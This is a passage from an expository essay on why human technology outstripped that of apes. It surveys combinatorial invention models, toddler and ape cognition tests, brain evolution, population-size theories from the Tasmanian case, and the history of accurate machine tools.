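Changing even one of these assumptions can make a large difference, as Weitzman's model and the five-technique example show. Cortês and colleagues suggest limiting invention by the number of inventors, but leave that for later work. The assumption that everything combines equally well is also doubtful. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, a few circuits became parts of many others, while most were of little use as parts.

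Patents provide a more direct test of whether inventions come from combinations. Youn, Strumsky and Bettencourt found that new building blocks have become much rarer in American patents, while new combinations continue to appear. *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein, 2015) quotes a press summary of the study, which says that most new patents combine existing ideas and "pretty much always have". In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues tested a later version of their model on world output and on American patents filed between 1835 and 2010, and they report that it explains the pattern of patent citations.

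*Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of new combinations in the language of patents up to two decades before the combinations appeared. This fits the idea that the next inventions lie close to existing ones, but it doesn't test whether the number of inventions should grow explosively.

Other evidence suggests a slowdown. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. Clancy's explanation is that inventors can use up the good combinations unless someone makes new connections that allow more. Output per person has also grown at a fairly steady rate for the past century, which is closer to the predictions of Weitzman and Jones than to endlessly accelerating growth.

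Koppl and colleagues themselves warn against extending such curves into the future. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, long before it reached the rates they had predicted.

The output and patent data also come only from people whose technology was already far beyond any animal's. To tell whether chimpanzees are just below a threshold or far below it, researchers would need to know how often chimpanzees try new combinations, how often these work, and how often the results become part of something else.

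## Are individual humans much better toolmakers than apes?

Someone with a steel saw can cut through a branch in a minute, which no chimpanzee could do at all, but that person didn't invent the saw and probably couldn't make one. To compare individuals fairly, researchers have to separate what people can work out for themselves from what others have handed down to them. MacLean (2016) makes a related distinction between how cumulative culture has shaped what humans know collectively and how humans became such cultural animals. Individual ability could matter a great deal to how humans became so cultural, even if it contributes little to what they know collectively.

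Tomasello (2007) argues that the ability to learn through other people and work with them, "not more individual brainpower", makes human thinking different. That year, Tomasello and four colleagues published a large test of this idea.

### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning from a demonstration.

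If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both kinds of task. If humans have instead evolved special skills for learning from others, there should be an early age at which children are ahead only on the social tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
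| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The overall pattern fits the second explanation, and Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the first. But the children also did better than both ape species on four physical tasks. One involved tracking a reward that had been moved out of sight, and the other three involved judging a cause before acting. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals* therefore wrongly reports that children did better only in social learning. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may be broader than they proposed. People may be unusually good at understanding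 causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts.

The stick task is the task in the battery closest to ordinary tool use, and the chimpanzees did far better at it than the children. But it was a single trial, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so they had had much longer to practise handling objects.

Young children are also poor at inventing tools, though much better at learning to make them. In 2011, Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a pipe cleaner and a problem like the one the crow Betty had solved by bending a wire into a hook. Children aged three to five consistently failed to make a hook, while eight-year-olds did about as well as adults. Yet even the youngest could easily make one after watching someone else do it.

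### Was it a fair comparison?

The most obvious difficulty is age. A two-year-old has most of its mental development ahead of it, while a ten-year-old chimpanzee is nearly grown up. Equal scores at those ages don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees are equally good at solving physical problems.

*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same age. At two, they did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children were doing better, while the apes were still at the level of two-year-olds. On social tasks, the children were ahead at two, and the gap then widened.

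This has two possible explanations. The children may have used their social skills to pick up language and other people's knowledge, which then improved their physical reasoning. Or human brains may simply go on developing in ways that ape brains don't. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the children were growing up in a human culture the whole time.

Differences in upbringing are a problem for the social tasks too. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, note that in studies like these the apes have usually grown up in institutions and take the tests in cages, while the children live with families that point things out to them every day. They compare this with early intelligence testing in the United States, where testers used tests that put recent immigrants at a disadvantage and then treated their low scores as inborn.

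Sometimes a small change to the procedure removes the difference between apes and children. One study found that about half of one-year-olds pointed at a toy they couldn't reach without first moving towards it, whereas apes always went as close as they could to the food before gesturing. But the food was six metres from the apes, while the toys were less than two metres from the children. When Leavens and colleagues watched 166 chimpanzees at distances closer to the children's, about half of them signalled from where they were.

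A human experimenter might also put apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the apes were bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects, and that boldness didn't predict how well an ape did on the social tasks. This makes fear an unlikely explanation, but a relaxed ape may still not know what pointing means.

Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to many other species. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes, yet ravens have nothing like chimpanzee technology. Tests on which ravens, chimpanzees and human toddlers get similar scores probably miss much of what building technology requires.

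### Apes raised among humans

Apes that grow up with people can be usefully compared with children, because they have some of the same access to human culture. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald, and continued for nine months. Gua was quicker at first to learn some everyday skills, but she never learned to speak. Donald started copying her food calls.

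Later projects lasted longer and included training apes to use symbols. Researchers call such apes "enculturated", though *What's Special about Human Imitation* notes that the word covers everything from raising an ape as a foster child to training it in one skill. Researchers also disagree about how deeply this upbringing changes an ape's mind.

Being raised among humans clearly improves apes' test scores. *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments* (Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer, 2011) compared these enculturated apes with apes from ordinary captive settings. The enculturated apes did better overall, especially at communication, and their scores were close to those already published for two-and-a-half-year-old children. In an earlier study of pointing, the apes did worse than the children on average, but Leavens and colleagues note that the only two raised in human surroundings,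 Chantek the orangutan and Erika the chimpanzee, did about as well as the children.

So part of the social gap in the 2007 battery probably comes from upbringing. But the comparison is again with toddlers, who go on to learn far more. The most accomplished toolmaker among human-reared apes is Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to break stones for their sharp edges. Vaesen thinks the experiments with Kanzi show very little about the mind, partly because his flakes may have been poor due to the shape of a bonobo's hand and arm. Even so, nobody has reported a human-reared ape that improved a tool over the years and passed the better version on.

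Living among people who have technology evidently doesn't turn an ape into a human-like engineer. The ape also needs to be able to learn what those people know, and this ability, whether social or general, belongs to the individual. The evidence is limited because there have been very few such apes, and their carers were usually trying to teach them language, not toolmaking. Teaching toolmaking to a whole community of enculturated apes over several generations would be a much better test.

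### Nine capacities or a few?

Tomasello's group locates the human advantage mainly in social skills. Vaesen argues that it is much broader, based mainly on comparing humans with chimpanzees on these nine capacities:

| Capacity | An example of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Hand-eye coordination | Humans have more brain tissue for controlling the hand |
| Body schema plasticity, or treating a tool as part of the body | No clear difference; brain cells in macaques adapted to a tool within five minutes |
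| Causal reasoning | Chimpanzees trained to use rakes didn't tell stiff ones from floppy ones |
| Function representation, or knowing what a tool is for | People keep a hammer for hammering; chimpanzees usually discard their tools |
| Executive control | People make plans for needs they don't yet feel |
| Social learning | Children copy even steps that they can see are useless |
| Teaching | Active teaching is extremely rare in chimpanzees, if it exists |
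| Social intelligence | People trade, specialise and share goals much more |
| Language | People can explain a technique in words |

Vaesen finds humans clearly ahead on all of these except body schema plasticity. Some of the differences now look smaller than they did in 2012. Chimpanzees at Goualougo reuse old puncturing sticks, and they may be teaching when they hand over a probe. Knowing an object's usual function can also keep chimpanzees from seeing another use for it. In one experiment, they didn't think to use water from their drinking dispenser to float a peanut within reach, but they used water from a new dispenser.

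The evidence on causal reasoning is mixed too. Most chimpanzees needed 25 to 125 trials to learn not to rake food into a hole in a table. But chimpanzees often avoid such traps straight away if they can move the food with their fingers. Handling a tool seems to use up attention that they need for the rest of the problem, which limits them as toolmakers but doesn't mean that they fail to understand traps.

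In a reply to Vaesen, Claudio Tennie and Harriet Over argue that a small number of social traits, such as accurate imitation and teaching, are enough to explain human tool use. Several of the nine differences could then be effects of culture rather than causes. A child surrounded by hammers, scissors and people who explain them will probably get better at thinking about causes and functions. Over many generations, natural selection for learning from others could also make a species more intelligent in general.

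Vaesen's best answer is that random experimentation becomes less practical as tools become more complicated. Trying something at random is reasonable if failure wastes a minute on a stone flake, but not if it wastes a month on a boat that sinks. It therefore makes more and more sense to copy what already works, but if everyone does that, improvement stops. Someone who understands roughly why a tool works can pick out the few changes worth trying. For example, a hunter whose trap catches frogs could make it bigger and change the bait to catch rabbits, without redesigning the mechanism.

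This is a good reason to think that individual reasoning helps technology grow, but it doesn't show that humans had better reasoning before they had much culture. Vaesen concedes that a list of individual abilities can't fully explain cumulative culture and researchers also need models of whole populations.

### Are toolmaking species better at physical problems?

If making tools depends on understanding the physical world, we might expect species that make elaborate tools to solve physical problems better than their close relatives. Taylor and Gray (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Is there a link between the crafting of tools and the evolution* and counted 70 nonhuman species that make tools in the wild. Only three "craft" them by reshaping material in several steps: chimpanzees, orangutans and New Caledonian crows.

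These three showed no clear advantage. Gorillas and rooks, for example, can also use one tool to fetch another, though neither makes tools in the wild. When apes had to turn a crank to bring food closer, half of the orangutans succeeded but only an eighth of the chimpanzees did, with gorillas and bonobos in between.

The tests are part of the problem. In one, an animal has to get food out of a tube without letting it fall through a hole in the bottom. Researchers then turn the tube over so that the hole is on top and harmless, and an animal that understands gravity should stop avoiding it. New Caledonian crows do stop, but so do woodpecker finches, which don't craft their tools, while adult humans keep avoiding the hole. The samples are also often tiny. One study of apes tested five orangutans, two chimpanzees, two bonobos and one gorilla.

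Taylor and Gray call the evidence for a link between toolmaking and physical reasoning "at best equivocal", which doesn't rule out a link. Tomasello's group found one when they gave their test battery to humans' two closest relatives. According to *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees were better at using tools and understanding physical causes, while bonobos did better on some social tasks. Wild bonobos rarely use tools to get food, so one would expect this difference if toolmaking and physical reasoning go together. The result doesn't show which came first, or whether chimpanzees did better simply because they handle objects more.

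### Technical reasoning and information capacity

The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argued in *The elephant in the room* (2020) that researchers had concentrated on social learning and neglected what they call technical reasoning, the ability to think about how objects act on each other. Someone who knows that a hard, sharp edge cuts softer material can predict what a flake will do to a stick, and can apply the same principle to a piece of glass they have never handled. On this account, learners who watch an expert work out what the tool is doing as well as copying the movements, which lets them use and improve the technique.

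Osiurak and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2016, using small chains of people who learned a construction task from each other. Learners' physical intelligence predicted their performance better than their social intelligence did, even when they could talk to the person teaching them. People with certain kinds of brain damage lose the ability both to use familiar tools and to solve new mechanical puzzles, which suggests that the two rely on some of the same abilities.

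Critics object that Osiurak and Reynaud underestimate chimpanzees, which solve a range of technical problems in the wild but often do badly in experiments in captivity. Others think that technical reasoning and social learning develop together and that ranking them makes little sense. The experiment with chains also compared people with other people, so differences in technical reasoning may explain why one person builds better than another but not why humans build better than chimpanzees.

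Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi propose a more general explanation in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that humans evolved a greater capacity to process information and share it between memory, attention and learning. They think it is hard to distinguish evidence for specialised human abilities, such as a talent for language or for understanding other minds, from the effects of this greater capacity, because tests of those abilities also require the subject to keep track of more information.

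A difference in degree could then look like a difference in kind. Suppose two animals use the same kind of thinking, but one can keep three parts of a tool in mind at once and the other can keep six. The first can consider only three pairs of parts, while the second can consider fifteen. The second might be able to plan a spear whose point, shaft and binding all have to fit together, while the first could only make each part separately, without planning how they would fit.

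In an earlier experiment, Cantlon, Piantadosi and two colleagues taught people and monkeys to nest one pair of brackets inside another. The monkeys learned this skill, which some researchers had thought unique to humans, but they needed more practice than people did. This is what one would expect if monkeys have less capacity than people, rather than lacking a special mental tool.

Human brains are roughly three times the size of those of great apes, which also suggests that something about individuals changed. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the brain is unlikely to have grown without some benefit. But a larger capacity would help people learn from others as well as solve problems alone, so Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory is largely compatible with the view that social learning matters, though not with the claim that humans differ from apes *only* in social skills. The theory would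 be hard to defend if apes with a fair upbringing kept up with humans on physical tasks throughout childhood but fell behind on social tasks that needed no more memory or attention.

### Can people improve what they don't understand?

If tools improve through technical reasoning, people should understand a device better as they improve it. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that people could slide towards or away from the centre.

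The wheel's speed depended on the position of its weights. Weights near the centre make a wheel easier to set spinning, and unevenly placed weights can give it a helpful push at the start. Participants worked in chains of five, and each had five tries at making the wheel faster. Each person after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster.

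The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding didn't improve. In a second version, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. The theories were mostly wrong or incomplete, and they tended to make the next person focus on one of the two factors and overlook the other.

This shows that a group can improve a device by keeping the versions that work, even if nobody understands it better than their predecessors did. It doesn't show that a group could start without any understanding. Every participant was an adult who knew what a wheel was, could compare speeds and knew that moving the weights might matter. They also only had to adjust the wheel, which somebody else had invented. Keeping the versions that work was enough to improve the positions of four sliding weights, but it may not be enough to get from a sharp stone to a bow, because people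 have to find new principles and combine parts to make one.

Osiurak, Reynaud and several colleagues published a partial replication in 2021 in which the wheels also improved, but this time people's understanding improved too. The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the second team changed some of the method. Together they suggest that understanding often grows as people improve a device, but that the improvement doesn't always depend on understanding.

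Real toolmakers seem to understand their tools only in part. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported in 2021 that Hadza bow makers in Tanzania understood some, but not all, of the mechanics of their bows. The bows still work very well, presumably because earlier makers kept designs that shot well even when they couldn't explain why.

### Explorers who starved

Explorers stranded in unfamiliar country are a harsher test of what individuals can work out alone. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses several such cases to argue that people survive mainly on inherited know-how rather than intelligence.

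In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a water fern. The explorers learned to gather and pound nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker even while eating large amounts of it. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably skipped steps in the traditional preparation that reduce the enzyme's effect. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who kept him alive until a rescue party arrived.

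More than a decade earlier, ice trapped the two ships of John Franklin's British naval expedition near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. The remaining 105 men abandoned the ships in 1848, and all of them died in a region where Inuit families had long raised children.

These men had ordinary human intelligence, better equipment than any ape and every reason to think hard, but they couldn't replace generations of local knowledge in time. The Franklin case is ambiguous, because the men were already in poor health and the land may not have been able to feed so many people at once, whatever they knew. Neither case compares humans with apes, and a chimpanzee left on King William Island would have died much sooner. Somebody also had to work out how to prepare nardoo and hunt seals through the ice in the first place. The explorers had months or at most a few years to do the same, so their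 failure doesn't show how much individual intelligence contributed when people had centuries.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island between 1903 and 1905. His small crew had plenty of supplies, but they also befriended the local Inuit, who taught them to dress in furs, build snow houses and handle sled dogs. Amundsen would probably not have invented these techniques alone in a lifetime, and no ape has learned so much from another community so quickly.

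## Why did human technology take off so late?

If people needed only a better brain to build advanced technology, they should have built it soon after they got that brain. We can test this with dates. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old.

| Event | Years ago | Distance from the end of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 3.3 m |
| Frontal and parietal brain areas expand in early humans | 1.7–1.5 million | 1.5–1.7 m |
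| Oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 | 30 cm |
| First farming | About 12,000 | 12 mm |
| First writing | A little over 5,000 | 5 mm |
| Steam-powered industry | About 250 | 0.25 mm |

Human brains reached their present size early. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), the oldest *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, had room for brains of about 1,400 millilitres, within today's range. The species therefore had brains this large for about the first 96% of its history, before anyone farmed. Neanderthals' brains were also this large, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,415 millilitres for 25 adults. But they died out about 40,000 years ago, so nobody knows what they would have done with more time.

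People began farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, within several thousand years of the end of the Ice Age. The climate became warmer and steadier for all of them, which explains the timing better than a new gene for intelligence. Some of these populations had been apart for tens of thousands of years, so such a gene could hardly have reached them all in time.

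A late take-off doesn't by itself rule against intelligence as the explanation, though. In models of how inventions build on each other, the number of techniques can grow slowly for a very long time before it eventually multiplies without limit. The dates are a problem only for the simplest version of the brain explanation, in which a modern-sized brain produces modern technology almost immediately.

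### Did the brain keep changing?

Someone who favours the brain explanation can also reply that the brain's shape matters, not just its size. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz scanned fossil skulls and made virtual casts of the space inside. In the oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls this space was long and low. It gradually became rounder, and only skulls less than 35,000 years old are as round inside as today's. The brain bulged particularly in the parietal area, which is involved in planning and tool use, and in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and contributes to language and working memory.

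Babies today develop the round shape within a few months around birth, when much of the brain's wiring is forming. Neubauer and colleagues therefore think that early brain development changed, and that the brain reached its modern organisation between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. If they are right, the gap between the modern brain and farming shrinks from 288,000 years to between 23,000 and 88,000 years.

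But the face also affects the shape of the skull. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, found a way to separate its influence from the brain's. A child's brain has nearly stopped growing by the age of five or six, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If early people had differently shaped brains, their children's skulls should already look different inside by that age, whereas a difference caused by the face should appear later.

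Zollikofer and colleagues digitally restored the skull of a child who died at about six or seven, some 160,000 years ago, at Herto in Ethiopia. They compared this skull and those of two other fossil children with the skulls of children today, and found no significant difference in the shape of the space inside. The fossil adults did differ from adults today, but the researchers conclude that their long braincases came from early people's larger faces, not from a different brain. They think the brain has changed little in 200,000 years.

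Three children are a very small sample, and their skulls were near the edge of the modern range, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. A cast also records only the brain's outer surface, which doesn't reliably indicate how the brain was wired or how well it worked.

Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested six models of evolution against skulls from early *Homo* onwards. Random drift and long periods of stability fitted the braincase data better than steady selection in one direction. This makes it less likely that constant selection for intelligence slowly drove technology forward. However, they had only eight groups of fossils, so they could easily have missed a short burst of selection.

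Artefacts don't clearly date a change in the brain either. Many supposed signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, vanish between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later return. *The acheulean handaxe* points out that an inherited improvement in the brain might explain why these signs appeared, but not why they disappeared. Sparse finds are also poor evidence that people had less capable minds. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* examines nearly complete records of the belongings of three African forager groups and concludes that many fully modern populations would leave little archaeological evidence of their modernity.

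### When fewer people share a skill

Skills that come and go are easier to explain if they depend on how many people practise them. The best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that the Tasmanians had lost some of their ancestors' skills. At the Rocky Cape site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, the bone tools had disappeared. People had probably used some of them to make warm clothing, so they may have lost the clothing too.

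Henrich's explanation doesn't require anyone to become less intelligent. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The more people try, the better the best attempt is likely to be. In each generation, average skill changes by:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

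- **Δz̄** is the change in average skill.
- **α** is how far a typical copy falls short of the original.
- **β** is how much the copies vary.
- ***N*** is the number of people who learn from each other.

Skill improves only if the number of learners, *N*, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A hard skill with α/β equal to 8 needs about 1,670 learners, while an easier one with α/β equal to 5 needs about 83. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, roughly Henrich's estimate for Tasmania, the hard skill starts to decay and the easier one keeps improving, but more slowly. This matches the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared.

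Henrich argues that a lack of need doesn't explain the Tasmanians' missing equipment. He compares them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but somewhat colder climate and hunted similar animals, yet had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools, including four they made only for this purpose. These foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

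Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the history. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. A toolmaker could make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than making the baskets and bark canoes that Tasmanians kept making. They also object that children in small societies learn largely from their parents. If people copy *only* their parents, the model predicts no effect of population size.

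Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original model had already dealt with this objection. If people copy the best person only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the population needed to keep improving stays the same. This is a good defense of the model, and they cite evidence that foragers do learn from skilled people outside the family. The criticism is stronger on the Tasmanian evidence, which they left for a separate paper. If the one well-documented loss was of an easy skill, difficulty probably wasn't why people lost it.

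Comparisons between living societies give mixed support for population size as an explanation. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested it alongside at least one other explanation, and only two supported it. The support comes mainly from farmers and herders. For example, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more varied and more complicated tools among 40 such groups. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that the risk of running out of food is a better predictor than population size among hunter-gatherers. Larger farming societies tend to have more specialists, who can spend more time practising one craft, so specialisation may account for some of the pattern.

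Henrich and colleagues object that these studies count everyone in a group, when what matters is how many people share information, including people in other groups. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until somebody measures who learns from whom.

Genetic estimates of ancient populations don't settle the question either. In simulations from *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, southern Africa's population peaked about 80,000 years ago, in a period when people there were engraving ochre and ostrich eggshells. But Vaesen and colleagues cite other estimates, in which African populations shrank between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago.

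### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can at least control who learns from whom. In 2013, Maxime Derex and three colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people design arrowheads and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. In larger groups, knowledge deteriorated less and people improved their designs more often.

But more contact isn't always better. *Collective minds* describes an experiment in which Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups of six to discover increasingly advanced chemical compounds in a virtual laboratory. Groups that worked in three pairs and swapped members twice got further than groups in which all six people worked together.

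When everyone can see everyone else's work, they tend to settle on the same solution, while separate pairs find different solutions that people can combine when they move. With too little contact, nobody brings the solutions together. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* suggests that hunter-gatherer camps may work similarly, since people live in small groups but sometimes move between them. The BaYaka of Central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, but nobody in one study knew all of them.

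These games show that groups of equally capable people can end up with very different technology because of their size and how their members are connected. But the games last minutes or hours and reward particular kinds of discovery, so they can't show how much population mattered 80,000 years ago.

### Regions that the rising sea separated

The seas that isolated Tasmania also cut the Americas and Australia off from the Old World. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer treats this separation as a natural experiment. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a region with more people invents more. Better technology then feeds more people, who invent still more. By his figures, the world's population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 900 million in 1800, which meant 225 times as many potential inventors. The early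 figures are little more than guesses, because researchers usually get them by multiplying the inhabited area by the population density of recent hunter-gatherers.

If the separated regions started with similar technology and population densities, the largest region should have advanced fastest. Kremer ranks their technology in 1500 in order of size, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. He also set the model's main parameter to match the Old World, then used the model to predict each region's population density in 1500.

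| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer acknowledges that the prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low. He calculates that four regions would fall into the right order by chance once in 24 times, or once in 120 if Flinders Island is included. Flinders is a small island near Tasmania whose inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

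But larger regions also tend to have more varied materials and more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate. With only four regions, we can't use the ranking to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The ranking is still strong evidence against the idea that technology advanced at the same speed everywhere. It is also hard to explain by differences in brains, because people in all four regions belonged to the same species and their ancestors already had modern-sized brains.

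Kremer also found some evidence that growth changed around 1800, but only when he left out the most recent decades. He thinks people may have become more productive inventors around then. One reason could be that they had begun to make much more accurate tools.

### Machines that make better machines

In 1769 the Scottish engineer James Watt patented a steam engine that would use much less fuel. Older engines, which Thomas Newcomen had introduced in 1712, cooled and reheated their cylinder on every stroke. They worked even with a badly fitting piston because a layer of water on top sealed the gaps. Watt wanted to keep the cylinder hot, which ruled out the water seal. He therefore needed a much rounder cylinder, but for years nobody could make him one.

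The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem in the mid-1770s with a new boring mill. In earlier mills, the cutter sat on the end of a bar supported only at its other end, so it tended to follow the bumps and bends of the rough casting. Wilkinson ran a stiff bar through the cylinder, supported it at both ends and moved the cutter along it, so the straightness of the hole depended on the bar instead of the casting. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was nowhere out by more than the thickness of an old shilling. This machine tool made a better engine possible, and one of the first of these engines went to Wilkinson's own ironworks, where it blew air into a blast furnace and so helped to make iron for more machines.

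Around 1800, the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a metal lathe for cutting accurate screws. A long "lead screw" moved the cutting tool along the workpiece, while gears kept the lead screw and the workpiece turning in step. A worker could cut a different thread by changing the gears. A sliding holder gripped the tool, so the result no longer depended on a steady hand. Other people had built screw-cutting lathes before, but Maudslay's was sturdy and accurate enough for regular workshop use.

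A screw-cutting lathe can make a screw more accurate than its own lead screw, although simply copying the lead screw would reproduce every error and add a few more. Machinists have several ways to do this, one of which is to average out the errors. Maudslay made a screw with 50 threads to the inch and fitted it with a nut 12 inches long. The nut touched 600 threads at once, so no single bad thread could move it far. If the errors were independent, averaging 600 of them would reduce the error to about a twenty-fourth, since the square root of 600 is about 24.

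Averaging doesn't help if all the threads are slightly too far apart, but a machinist can measure the error and add a small mechanism that shifts the tool by the opposite amount. The more accurate screw cut this way can then become the lead screw for the next lathe.

A flat surface is even more surprising, because a worker can make one without having a flat surface to copy. If two metal plates fit together perfectly, they may both be flat, but one may also bulge into a hollow in the other. The solution is to use three plates and work on them until every pair fits. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the height of the bulge in each, with a hollow counting as negative. Two plates fit if their bulges add up to zero, so:

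*a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0

The first two equations make *b* and *c* equal, so the third makes them both zero, and *a* is zero too. All three plates could still share a slight twist, like a propeller blade, so the worker gives one plate a quarter turn and checks the fit again. Maudslay's workshop used very flat plates as a standard, and Joseph Whitworth, who had worked there, later promoted the three-plate method. He recommended scraping down the high spots instead of grinding the plates together. Flat plates helped workers make straight slides for lathes and other machines.

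Improving a machine still depended on people noticing its errors, finding their causes and caring enough to remove them. But once a workshop had a better screw or a flatter plate, an ordinary machinist could do work that the best craftsman of the previous generation couldn't.

Nathan Rosenberg (1963) studied how machine tools developed in the United States in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles do very different things, but their makers all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal. Rosenberg called this "technological convergence". A toolmaker could solve a problem for one industry and sell the solution to others. In the early 1860s, for example, Joseph Brown of Rhode Island designed a milling machine to cut the spiral grooves in drills, which workers had been filing by hand. A gunmaker needed the drills for muskets, but the machine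 could cut many other shapes, and other industries soon adopted it.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, emphasises that toolmakers built up a shared pool of knowledge. They connected industries much as the people who changed partners connected the pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, notes that many types of firm, not only specialist toolmakers, invented, made and sold machine tools.

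### Writing, energy, markets and science

Accurate machine tools explain how people could build good steam engines, but not why they wanted to, or why it happened first in Britain.

Writing let people keep more knowledge than anyone could remember, and printing spread it much more cheaply. Both grew out of earlier technology. The first scribes in Mesopotamia pressed marks into clay, mostly to keep accounts, and relied on farmers to grow surplus food. The Inca ran an empire without writing, using knotted cords for records, but it is hard to imagine an industrial economy without written accounts and technical drawings.

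Coal provided far more energy than Britain's woods could have supplied, but miners needed technology to reach it because deep mines kept flooding. Newcomen's engines pumped the water out. They wasted a lot of fuel, but fuel was cheap at a coal mine, so even an inefficient engine was worth running. This gave engineers a practical reason to keep building and improving them.

Markets made expensive tools worthwhile. A boring mill is a poor investment if it will make only one cylinder. Ships, roads and canals, which are themselves technology, brought more customers within reach. Laws, credit and trust between strangers also mattered, and these aren't technology in the ordinary sense, although people used written records to support them.

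Science contributed more to the engine than to the boring mill. In the seventeenth century, experiments with air pumps showed that the atmosphere could push a piston into a vacuum, which is how Newcomen's engine worked. Those experiments relied on skilled metalworkers and glassmakers. Wilkinson and Maudslay seem to have relied mainly on workshop experience.

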